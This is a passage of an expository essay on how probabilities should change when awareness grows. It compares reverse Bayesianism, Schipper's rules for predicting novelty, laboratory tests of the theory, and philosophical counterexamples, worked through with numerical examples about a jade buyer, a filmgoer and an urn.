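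De Canson also considers someone who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems, and who therefore has no "neither" category to split. She regards this as a mistake about what is necessary. Orthodox Bayesianism already has trouble with people who fail to recognize necessary truths, so she thinks that awareness growth adds no new difficulty. This may be a fair answer in the book example, and she notes that the usual examples in the literature are not of this kind. But de Blanc's agents are in the same position as the person in her example. His finite-state models contain exactly the states that the programmer wrote down, and the probabilities of moving to those states add up to one, so the agent in the four-place corridor assigns no probability to being somewhere else.

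Neither account fits the buyer who adopts mineral proportions. Despite the talk of replacement, Steele and Stefánsson only ever add claims to the list, so "jade" would stay on it. De Canson also keeps every old proposition, as a combination of new ones, so "jade" would have to correspond to an exact set of compositions, and the new classification gives no reason to prefer one such set to another. The buyer could reach the new classification in two steps, by adding the proportions to her old concepts, which is refinement, and then dropping "jade". The second step is a loss of awareness, which an account of how awareness grows does not cover.

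### Which kind is an ontological crisis?

An ontological crisis best fits reconceptualization, since refinement gives every new state a default utility and expansion leaves the old states in place. But expansion can do as much damage if the agent stops believing in the old possibilities. As Steele and Stefánsson's discussion of catch-alls suggests, an agent could add quantum theory to its list of theories alongside Newton's. Its temperature goal would keep its old meaning in every Newtonian world, but once the evidence convinced the agent that the world is quantum, it would consider all the worlds where its goal was defined very unlikely. The move to quantum physics is both an expansion of the agent's list of theories and a reconceptualization of what is in the room.

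De Blanc's corridor, which turns out to have five places instead of four, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. It looks like an expansion because the agent gains a place, and the other four places match the old four if we leave out the middle one. But a step right from the second place used to lead to the third and now leads to the middle. In a refinement, the middle place would project to a single old place, but de Blanc's best map divides it almost evenly between two. The other four new places each map to one old place, so too much of the old model survives for a reconceptualization. Under Steele and Stefánsson's test, the change would count as an expansion, because there are more possibilities and none is longer. But to apply the test, someone must first decide which of the five places the agent used to call the third.

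## Reverse Bayesianism: how beliefs are carried over

When the buyer hears of maw-sit-sit, jade and plain stone stay on her list with their old meanings, so she does not have to match old possibilities to new ones, as the agent in the corridor had to. She only has to decide how probable jade and plain stone are now that the box might hold something else. Karni and Vierø, whose theory appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, prove that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions will keep the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio.

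She can't use Bayes' rule, the ordinary way of learning from evidence, to carry her beliefs over to a larger set of possibilities. When she learns that an event has happened, she drops every state outside it and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. This can only remove possibilities, and a state with probability zero stays at zero when scaled.

### Choices before and after a discovery

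Karni and Vierø infer beliefs from choices, so they need more choices than the buyer faces. They let her imagine bets on what the box holds, such as one that pays jade if the box holds plain stone and money if it holds jade. A bet may also pay a lottery, such as a 30 per cent chance of jade and a 70 per cent chance of plain stone. She ranks all these imagined acts. Below, f ≽ g means she likes f at least as much as g, and f ≻ g means she likes f more.

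At each level of awareness, Karni and Vierø ask her ranking to meet five conditions, all standard in the theory of expected utility:

- She can compare any two acts, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h (*weak order*).
- If f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse (*Archimedean*).
- Mixing two acts with the same third act does not change their order. For any h and any α between 0 and 1, zero excluded, f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h (*independence*).
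- Suppose two acts differ only in an event that she considers possible, where one pays lottery p and the other pays lottery q. She ranks the acts as she ranks p and q themselves (*monotonicity*).
- She strictly prefers some act to some other (*nontriviality*).

Anscombe and Aumann proved in 1963 that someone who meets these conditions ranks acts by expected utility. Her choices determine her probabilities, and they determine her utilities once she picks a zero and a unit.

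A discovery changes the set of acts, so a new ranking, ≽₁, replaces the old one, ≽₀. Karni and Vierø connect the two with three further axioms.

*Invariant risk preferences* requires that the discovery not change how the buyer ranks lotteries over consequences she knows both before and after it. For any two such lotteries, p ≽₀ q exactly when p ≽₁ q. She was indifferent between the money and an even chance of jade or plain stone, so she must still be indifferent after she hears of maw-sit-sit.

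*Awareness consistency* applies when she discovers a new consequence. Let S₀ be the states she considered possible before the discovery and S₁ the larger set she considers possible after it. Take two old acts, f and g, and extend them to acts f′ and g′ on S₁. In every old state, f′ gives the same result as f, and g′ the same result as g. In every new state, f′ and g′ give the same result as each other. Then f ≽₀ g exactly when f′ ≽₁ g′. This resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two acts should not depend on states where they give the same result.

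*Projection consistency* applies when she discovers a new act, which splits each old state s into an event E(s) containing several new states. Take two acts that differ only in the old states s and t. One pays lottery p in s and p* in t, and the other pays q in s and q* in t. Then

(p in s, p* in t) ≽₀ (q in s, q* in t) exactly when (p in E(s), p* in E(t)) ≽₁ (q in E(s), q* in E(t)),

where both acts on each side pay the same as each other everywhere else.

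Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, mention a result by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid that the invariant risk preferences axiom follows from the other axioms. To see why for a new consequence, let f pay p in every old state and let g pay q. By awareness consistency, she ranks p and q before the discovery the same way she ranks f′ and g′ after it. Those two acts differ only in the old states, which she still considers possible, so by monotonicity she ranks them the same way she now ranks p and q.

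### Why the ratios stay the same

Karni and Vierø's Theorem 1 covers new consequences. A person's choices satisfy the five conditions at both levels, together with invariant risk preferences and awareness consistency, if and only if she maximizes expected utility at both levels, gives the old consequences the same utilities as before, and has probabilities that satisfy

P₁(s) / P₁(t) = P₀(s) / P₀(t) for all states s and t in S₀.

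P₀ is her probability before the discovery and P₁ her probability after it. The theorem leaves the new consequence's utility open.

The proof compares the expected utilities of f′ and g′. New states add the same amount to both, so they cancel, and f′ ≽₁ g′ exactly when

Σ P₁(s) U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P₁(s) U(g(s)), summing over the old states only.

Before the discovery, f ≽₀ g exactly when the same inequality held with P₀ in place of P₁. Awareness consistency requires the two inequalities to agree for every pair of old acts. P₀ and the part of P₁ that covers the old states therefore produce the same ranking. Since a ranking determines probabilities uniquely, the two can differ only in scale:

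P₀(s) = P₁(s) / P₁(S₀).

Suppose the buyer gives maw-sit-sit a probability of 0.2. The old states share the remaining 0.8, so jade gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and plain stone gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Jade is still 1.5 times as probable as plain stone.

The axiom rules out her losing a preference that concerns only jade and plain stone when she has learned nothing about either. A bet that pays whatever stone the box holds had an expected utility of 0.6, and a bet that always pays the money had 0.5. Suppose both now pay the money if the box holds maw-sit-sit. The bet on the stone is worth 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the other is still worth 0.5. The gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.08, but no probability below 1 for maw-sit-sit could close it. If she had instead taken the whole 0.2 from jade, leaving jade and plain stone at 0.4 each, the two bets would have tied and she would have lost her preference.

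### New acts and links once thought impossible

For new acts, Karni and Vierø's Theorem 2 replaces awareness consistency with projection consistency and gives

P₁(E(s)) / P₁(E(t)) = P₀(s) / P₀(t).

The events E(s) together cover all the new states, so their probabilities add up to one, as the old probabilities did. Keeping the ratios therefore keeps the probabilities too. If the buyer learns that she could buy a second box, the event that the original box holds jade still has probability 0.6. That event now contains two states that she takes seriously, one with jade in the second box and one with plain stone. The theorem does not determine how the 0.6 is split between them.

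A person may also know an act and a consequence without believing that one could lead to the other. Karni and Vierø's example comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water became a breeding ground for the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the link between them. Like the discovery about the speed of light, the discovery of this link gave positive probability to states that previously had none.

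Theorem 3 applies the same rule to these states, using a version of awareness consistency for links. The probabilities of all the states that a person considers possible both before and after the discovery keep the same ratios to one another. So far the buyer has ruled out finding money in the box. If a dealer convinces her that one box in ten holds money, her probability of jade falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and her probability of plain stone from 0.4 to 0.36.

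If she then learns that the dealer was lying, she removes the money state and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. This is ordinary Bayesian conditioning, and it returns her to 0.6 and 0.4. The formula P₀(s) = P₁(s) / P₁(S₀) is Bayes' rule with the later probabilities used as the prior, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism. Someone who began with 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2 and then learned that the box did not hold maw-sit-sit would also arrive at the buyer's old beliefs.

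Discoveries often come with ordinary evidence, which can change the ratios that reverse Bayesianism preserves. If the dealer tells the buyer about maw-sit-sit and also mentions that he is nearly out of plain stone, she has a reason to change the odds of jade against plain stone. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), the agent first extends her old probabilities to the larger set of states, then conditions on whatever she has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the second step changes nothing.

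### The probability of the new event

To use Bayes' rule forwards, the buyer needs only her old probabilities and the evidence. To use it backwards, she also needs P₁(S₀), the share of probability that the old states keep. The axioms do not supply this share, so the 0.2 for maw-sit-sit was an assumption. Any other number between 0 and 1 would also have satisfied Theorem 1, and the choice can change what she does. The table compares the box with the sure payment, which is still worth 0.5, for two possible utilities of the new stone.

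| Probability of maw-sit-sit | Jade | Plain stone | Value of the box if the new stone has utility 0 | Value of the box if it has utility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If maw-sit-sit is worth no more to her than plain stone, she should switch to the payment once its probability passes one in six.

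Karni and Vierø think this is not a serious limitation, though they acknowledge it may look like one, because Bayesian theory does not tell anyone what prior to start with either. Savage derived the prior from a person's preferences over acts, and Karni and Vierø can derive the new probabilities from her preferences after the discovery. For example, the buyer might be offered a bet that pays jade if the box holds maw-sit-sit and plain stone otherwise, or a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of jade and an 80 per cent chance of plain stone. If she is indifferent between them, her probability for maw-sit-sit is 0.2. Given that number, the theory also determines her probabilities for jade and plain stone.

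The comparison is fair, but a Bayesian needs a prior only once, after which the evidence determines her beliefs, while a reverse Bayesian needs a new probability at every discovery. An observer can't predict her next choice until she has settled on that probability.

Some applications impose a minimal condition instead. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies someone who offers contracts to a party whose costs she does not know. The model assumes that she is wary, meaning that when she becomes aware of new cost levels, she gives at least some of them a positive probability. If the highest or lowest possible cost is new, she must give it a positive probability. This rules out the top row of the table, but not the others.

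### Dividing probability among new states

Two other proposals add more structure. The first, by Chakravarty and colleagues, deals with discoveries that create several new states at once. It assumes *act independence*, which means the agent learns nothing about the result of one act from the result of another. In their examples, the assumption probably holds for whether fracking contaminates groundwater and whether imported liquefied gas causes a fire. It fails for whether someone catches HIV from a shared needle and whether she catches it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is.

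Suppose the buyer learns that she could buy a second box and that it has an even chance of holding jade. Under reverse Bayesianism, her probability of jade in the original box stays at 0.6. Under independence, she splits that 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 equally between the two possible contents of the second box. She ends up with 0.3 for jade in both boxes, 0.3 for jade in the original only, 0.2 for jade in the second only, and 0.2 for jade in neither.

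If both boxes came from the same dealer, independence would be a poor assumption. Chakravarty and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the original box holds jade with probability p, the second holds it with probability δ, and the correlation between the two events is ρ, then the probability of jade in both is

δp + ρ √(δ(1 − δ) p(1 − p)).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the probability of jade in both boxes rises from 0.3 to about 0.42, and the probability of jade in neither rises from 0.2 to about 0.32. She now needs to know the correlation as well as the probability of jade in each box.

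A new consequence can create even more states. Suppose again that the boxes' contents are independent, and that she hears of maw-sit-sit and learns that the original box holds it with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. The four old states then have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the five new ones have the remaining 0.28.

| Original box | Second box: jade | Second box: plain stone | Second box: maw-sit-sit |
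|---|---|---|---|
| Jade | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.048 |
| Plain stone | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| Maw-sit-sit | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

The method derives nine probabilities from two, but it takes those two as given. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns them as part of the discovery. In their work on accident law, for example, people can work them out from a court's announcement of a new standard of care. With only one box, the buyer takes just one new state seriously, so act independence adds nothing and she still has to find the 0.2 herself.

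### Rules for expecting something new

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, takes a different approach to the missing number. His decision maker draws objects one at a time. At the start she can't name any kind of object, but she can think about events such as "the next object will be of a new kind" or "the third object will be of the same kind as the first". She can bet on these events, so she can have probabilities for them.

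Schipper assumes that the conditions of sampling do not change. She therefore considers two histories equally likely if they have the same pattern of repetition, such as "two of one kind, then one of another" and "one of one kind, then two of another". She rules out no pattern in advance. He also assumes that her probability for a new kind depends only on how many draws she has made and how many kinds she has seen, and that her probability for a known kind depends only on the number of draws and how often that kind has come up. Suppose she has made T draws, seen k kinds, and drawn kind j a total of nⱼ times. Her probabilities for the next draw must then take the form

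P(new kind) = (θ + αk) / (T + θ)

P(kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

for some α from 0 up to but not including 1, and some θ greater than −α. A larger θ means that she expected more novelty from the beginning, and a larger α means that past novelties make her expect more of them. Statisticians already knew this rule from work on the discovery of species. Schipper's contribution is to derive it from choices. With α = 0 it becomes a rule that Ewens introduced in population genetics in 1972, and with θ = 1 as well it becomes one that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

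Suppose the buyer has opened ten boxes and found jade in six and plain stone in four. These rules give her the following probabilities for the next box.

| Rule | Jade | Plain stone | Something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (α = 0, θ = 1) | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.091 |
| Ewens, with θ = 2.5 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| Two parameters (α = 0.5, θ = 1) | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.182 |

The Ewens rule with θ = 2.5 reproduces the numbers assumed earlier. Schipper shows how to find θ under this rule from a single choice. After her first draw, she names the sure amount she considers as good as a bet that pays a prize if the next object is of a new kind. If the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, a sure amount with utility v implies θ = v / (1 − v). A θ of 2.5 corresponds to a v of about 0.71, so after one box of jade she would have to think it about 71 per cent likely that the next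 box holds something else.

Both probabilities for known kinds have the same denominator, so their ratio depends only on how often each kind has come up. Drawing something new does not change those counts. If the eleventh box holds maw-sit-sit, the Ewens rule gives jade 0.444, plain stone 0.296, maw-sit-sit 0.074 and another new kind 0.185, and jade is still one and a half times as probable as plain stone. All three rules therefore satisfy reverse Bayesianism. Schipper also shows that reverse Bayesianism does not follow from the assumption of unchanging conditions alone.

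A rule that Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 violates it. The rule adds λ/k to each kind's count, where λ is a positive constant and k is again the number of known kinds. With λ = 2 and two known kinds, the ratio of jade to plain stone is 7 to 5, or 1.4. When maw-sit-sit becomes the third known kind, the ratio rises to about 1.43, although nobody has drawn any more jade. Schipper suggests that Kuipers may not have had sampling under similar conditions in mind.

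These rules help the original buyer less than the table suggests. She has one closed box and no record of earlier ones. She also gave jade and plain stone a total probability of 1, leaving none for anything new, whereas Schipper's decision maker knows from the start that she may be unaware of something. Finally, under Schipper's rules, beliefs change only in response to what someone draws, and the buyer heard about maw-sit-sit without finding it in a box.

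### Do people keep the ratios?

In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in the laboratory. The designs and figures below come from their 2021 working paper and from slides they presented in 2023.

One experiment, with 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, used an urn of 60 balls. Of these, 36 were worth 190 tokens and 24 were worth 80, but the participants did not know how many there were of each. They watched 20 draws with replacement, then estimated the probability of each prize under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new balls were worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. Everyone then estimated the probabilities again. The proportions in the urn happen to match the jade buyer's probabilities.

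| Prize | Share of the urn before | Share after | Actual fall | Average fall in estimates, across four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 tokens | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.108 to 0.136 |
| 80 tokens | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.075 to 0.102 |
| New prize | 0 | 0.20 | | |

Becker and colleagues also varied the kind of surprise, which is why there were four groups. They wanted an event that participants could not foresee and that affected their pay, but they could not arrange one without deceiving the participants. So they told some participants that the urn held "two and only two prizes", which was true at the time, and settled the payment for their first answers before adding the new balls. They warned the others that new balls might be added, and let the new balls affect the payment for their first answers.

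The warning made little difference to what people expected. Participants could leave room for an unknown prize by giving estimates that added up to less than one. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that added up to exactly one, including 182 of the 193 who had received the warning. Afterwards, 44 people left some room, compared with 10 before.

The average ratio between the estimates for the two old prizes changed by less than 0.04 in every group, against a true ratio of 0.67. But only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios Becker and colleagues could compare kept exactly the same ratio. In three groups, about as many ratios rose as fell. In the fourth, whose members had received the warning and then saw the high prize, 61 of 100 moved one way and 29 the other, which is unlikely to be chance. The evidence supports reverse Bayesianism better as a description of the average participant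 than of each individual.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary exploration. At Warwick Business School, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours were inside. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of any other colour. When a third or fourth colour appeared, the ratios between their estimates for the old colours showed no systematic change that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In one urn, 75 of 169 participants kept the ratio exactly, but 46 of them had left all their old estimates unchanged. Becker and colleagues suspect that a button for refilling previous answers may partly explain this.

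After a new colour appeared, however, participants' estimates for it and for any further unknown colours added up to more than they had previously given to unknown colours as a whole. Psychologists call this unpacking bias. People can thus keep the ratios among old possibilities while misjudging how much probability to move to the new ones. About a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

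In both experiments, keeping the ratio was the right answer. Adding balls to an urn does not change the balls already there, and Becker and colleagues point out that anyone who uses this information properly must keep the old odds. The published version adds a situation in which the old regime might have ended altogether, and participants in it eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one.

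## When old probability ratios should not be kept

Some discoveries, unlike the new balls in Becker's urn, bear on the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can then change the ratios without being irrational, so reverse Bayesianism is not a general rule of rationality. Their version of the rule is broader than Karni and Vierø's theorem because it applies to simple claims such as "French" or "thriller". Under it, if two mutually exclusive claims both had positive probability, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same when awareness grows.

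### Two counterexamples

In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had never occurred to him, and he begins to doubt the affair.

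| Reason for the visit | Relationship | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic meeting | Affair | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary visit | Warm friends | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Planning the party | Warm friends | none | 0.60 |

An affair used to be four times as probable as friendship and is now less than half as probable (0.32 against 0.68), although the ratio between the first two rows is still four to one. Karni and Vierø's theorem is about complete states like these rows, and a new state always excludes the old ones. But "They are warm friends" is true in both an old state and the new one, so it gains probability when the new state does. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible if it is applied only to states.

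Their example of refinement is the filmgoer who realizes that a film's language may be easy or difficult. Suppose she had considered a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she now expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she gives easy language a probability of 0.9, and thinks a thriller has a probability of 2/3 if the language is easy and 1/4 if it is difficult, her new probability for a thriller is

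0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.625.

The odds have moved from even to five to three, although nobody has told her anything about tonight's film.

One could object that she should have expected a thriller, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had not thought of language as something that could make a film difficult. She had most of what she needed for the inference, and the new distinction supplied the rest.

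### Awareness rigidity

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism often derive it from a more basic idea. When a person learns that E is true and conditions on it, her probabilities given E stay as they were. Philosophers call this *rigidity*. Steele and Stefánsson formulate a counterpart for growing awareness, *awareness rigidity*. Let T* be the narrowest old claim that used to cover every possibility. Then, for every old claim A,

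P₁(A | T*) = P₀(A).

In the party example, T* is "a romantic meeting or an ordinary visit". Given T*, the probability of an affair is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8, the same as before. The man therefore satisfies awareness rigidity while breaking reverse Bayesianism for claims, which is the stronger rule. For Karni and Vierø's states, awareness rigidity amounts to their formula with T* in place of the old state space S₀.

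The filmgoer also violates awareness rigidity. Refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so T* covers all the new ones, and the condition would require her probability for a thriller to stay at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the condition for refinement. They leave the question open for expansion, because a new idea might change even beliefs that are conditional on the old possibilities.

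They think the problem arises because awareness growth changes how a claim relates to other claims, as when "thriller" comes to cover four possibilities instead of two. Since every old claim changes in this way, they see no clear boundary between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it leaves alone.

This explains why nothing guarantees the old ratios, but not when they should change. Thinking of drama also changes the set of possibilities for "French", yet it seems to give the filmgoer no reason to revise the odds of French against German. In the counterexamples, the ratios should change because the new claim is evidence for one old claim over another. Steele and Stefánsson therefore propose a restricted rule that keeps the ratio between two claims only when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison.

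### Two cases with the same structure

The restricted rule needs a definition of irrelevance. A discovery is irrelevant to the ratio of A to B if the new possibilities exclude both, or if A and B would have their old ratio given that one of the new possibilities is true. Mahtani (2021) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of this kind gives the right results.

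In her example of the singer in the shower, the guest has thought of only one tenant, Bob, so she at first gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three claims about who is singing: "the landlord", "Bob" and "a tenant". If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their one-to-one ratio when the guest thinks of another tenant, that tenant gets zero. Applying the rule only to claims that exclude each other gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" would each stay at 0.5, and "Bob" would have to stay equal to "the landlord", which again leaves zero for the other tenant.

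The restricted rule does better. It keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely, since the new possibility excludes both, and lets the other ratios change. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, which is reasonable.

Mahtani's second case concerns the toss of a fair ten pence piece. Someone believes that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion, so she gives heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some of the coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and lion, so the restricted rule keeps the probabilities of those two equal.

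| Probabilities if the new possibility gets 0.2 | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted rule, in both cases | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reasonable answer for the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reasonable answer for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The rule assigns probability 0.6 to a fair coin landing tails. The two cases have the same old probabilities and the same logical relations but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only those probabilities and relations can be right about both. Mahtani concludes that we must also consider a person's dispositional attitudes to claims the person is unaware of.

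### What the defenders assume

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the general rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). He assumes that a person should change her beliefs only where she has a reason to, and that finding her list of possibilities too coarse is not by itself a reason to change her probabilities for the items already on it. When the list expands, she should likewise conserve the relations between her old beliefs. The filmgoer case casts doubt on the second assumption, since thinking of language difficulty seems to give her a reason to change her old probabilities. Mahtani's cases show that the advice can conflict with itself. The guest already had Bob, "a tenant" and the landlord as possibilities, and unless she ignores the new tenant, she cannot conserve both the relation between Bob and the landlord and the relation between "a tenant" and the landlord.

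Steele and Stefánsson regard it as ad hoc to defend the old odds by saying that the filmgoer first splits her possibilities, keeping those odds, and then revises her beliefs about the language. With the numbers above, the first stage would leave the probability of a thriller at 0.5, which requires a probability of 0.6 for easy language. The second stage would raise 0.6 to 0.9. But she knew about the owner throughout, so she never gave easy language a probability of only 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson call the second stage an odd, spontaneous learning event.

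They also consider the reply that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, so the rule never applied to it. This saves the rule but makes it much less interesting, because if every discovery replaced every proposition, there would be no ratios left to keep.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn defend a narrower position in *New theory about old evidence* (2016). By analogy with Bayes' rule, they hold that the new probabilities should respect the old ones wherever the two overlap. They consider scientific theories that exclude one another, so the party problem arises for predictions but not among the theories. For example, nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and according to Steele and Stefánsson, learning of and accepting special relativity changed their relative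 confidence in the possible answers.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages: a person first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can even state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. His argument seems right about the shower, where the guest has to work out whether she has added a singer or split "a tenant" in two. It is less clear that the argument separates the shower from the coin, since Stonehenge is related to tails as the other tenant is to "a tenant". The coin differs because she knows it is fair.

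With the catch-all that de Canson defends, the guest could have given the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and "some other tenant" 0.2 from the beginning. The coin's owner could have given heads 0.5, lion 0.3 and "tails with some other picture" 0.2. Neither would then have to change these probabilities when they thought of the new possibilities. However, Mahtani's characters didn't set aside any probability for possibilities they hadn't thought of, and people often don't. A catch-all would have been a better starting point for them, but it doesn't determine how they should revise the probabilities they have.

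Bradley, Wenmackers and Romeijn all appeal to the analogy with ordinary learning. Pettigrew examines it by applying arguments for Bayes' rule to growing awareness. One argument favours the plan for changing beliefs with the highest expected payoff. A person can't use it here because her old possibilities don't specify what she might become aware of, so she can't calculate the expectation. An observer could calculate it with probabilities that extend her old ones, and would find that she should keep their ratios. But whether to extend the old probabilities is the question at issue. Another argument, based on avoiding sure losses, requires only that her old probability be a weighted average of those she might move to. She could plan to drop from 1/2 to 5/12 after one discovery, for no good reason, as long as she also planned to rise to 7/12 after another.

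Pettigrew adds a counterexample in which someone who knows nothing about her friend's politics gives "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. When she learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, she may reasonably give all four positions 1/4, which raises "liberal" to 1/2. This depends on her having spread her probabilities evenly for lack of information. The jade buyer did not arrive at 0.6 and 0.4 that way, so hearing of nephrite and jadeite gives her no similar reason to raise her probability for jade.

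### Evidence that nobody foresaw

Perhaps the counterexamples combine becoming aware with receiving evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence*, by the economist Evan Piermont, provides a way to separate them. A patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He could not have conditioned on the test result before, because he had no probability for C2, but he can extend his old probabilities to A, B, C1 and C2 and then condition on it.

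| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extending | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as probable as B, because the evidence excludes no part of either. A was also twice as probable as C, but is now four times as probable. In general, the odds between two old events can change only if the evidence excludes part of at least one of them. If it excludes part of only one, any change in the odds favours the other. Splitting C evenly is only one way to extend the old probabilities, so the theory usually permits many final beliefs.

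The filmgoer doesn't fit this pattern because she rules nothing out. She thinks difficult language is unlikely but possible, so Piermont's rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism and would keep her probability for a thriller at 0.5.

To accommodate her, a modeller could add another dimension, such as how the owner chooses films, and let her learn something about it. This evidence would apply to both thrillers and comedies, and Piermont's rule would then require only that events with probability zero stay at zero. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts and finds this flexibility appealing, because the old beliefs had no connection to the new dimension. But a model that can fit any change in the filmgoer's beliefs cannot support the rule that she appeared to break.

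Piermont also grants that becoming aware of a possibility can itself be informative. A card player sees his opponent make moves that no sensible person would make under the rules he knows, and concludes that the opponent is irrational. When he discovers that the game has two variants, he learns nothing about the rules of either, but he now thinks it much more likely that his opponent is playing sensibly by other rules. Similarly, in the party case, the man has still observed only that his partner entered the house, but the new idea changes what that observation supports.

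### Discoveries that rule out old states

Piermont's patient rules out a possibility that he has only just heard of. In 2021, Karni and Vierø, with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, published an amendment for discoveries that rule out an old possibility. Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will miss next month's competition but be ready next year. He thinks taking it would give him an even chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, and that anyone who takes it will miss next month's competition and may never compete again.

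| If he takes the drug | If he does not | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready next month | Ready next year | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ready next year | Ready next year | 0.5 | positive |
| Never competes again | Ready next year | not conceived | positive |

Under the original theorem, every state that a person considered possible before a discovery must remain possible afterward. The amendment weakens awareness consistency so that it compares only bets that differ solely in states the person considers possible both before and after the discovery. Probability ratios then stay the same among those states. In the athlete's case only one such state is left, so the amended rule does not constrain his beliefs. The same would be true for the jade buyer if a discovery ruled out either of her two states.

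They justify the amendment by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support, never establish, a true one, so it is reasonable to drop a state that the evidence falsifies and keep the relative beliefs about the rest. This argument is incomplete, because evidence can also make one hypothesis less probable than another without falsifying it. The man in the party example still thinks an affair possible, and the filmgoer does not rule out a comedy.

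The athlete could also reach the same beliefs in two steps, by first adding the new state and later dropping the old one. Karni and his co-authors point out that the difference matters if he has to decide between the steps, when he might still take the drug. An experimenter could tell whether he took one step or two by eliciting his odds immediately after the discovery and again later. The same experiment would be relevant to the filmgoer, because her defenders' argument requires that she held the old odds at least briefly.

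### A little doubt about the prior

In an October 2025 note, Schipper asks why anyone should keep her old probability ratios when the list of possibilities behind them proves defective. His agent starts with a single claim, p, and two candidate priors, one giving p a probability of 1/2 and the other 2/3. She also assigns each prior a probability that measures her confidence in it, and she adopts the one she is most confident in. If she assigns 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, her probability for p is 1/2.

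She then becomes aware of a second claim, q, and must divide each candidate's probabilities between q and not-q. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how. In Schipper's example, she considers ten ways to divide the first candidate's probabilities, with equal confidence in each, and only one way to divide the second's. Her confidence in each version of the first is now 0.9 / 10 = 0.09, while her confidence in the single version of the second is still 0.1. She adopts the second, and her probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer would conclude that she had broken the rule, although she followed it for each candidate and for her confidence in them. This can happen however small her initial doubt about the first candidate is. If she starts with confidence 0.99 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and considers a hundred ways to divide the first, her confidence in each version of it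 is 0.0099 and she still adopts the second.

Schipper's note gives the wrong figures, 2/4, 1/4, 1/16 and 3/16, for the divided version of the second candidate. The first two belong to the states where p is true, and they add up to 3/4 instead of 2/3. He may have copied the figures from his urn example, which has the same four numbers. The argument holds with the figures from an earlier example in the note, 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

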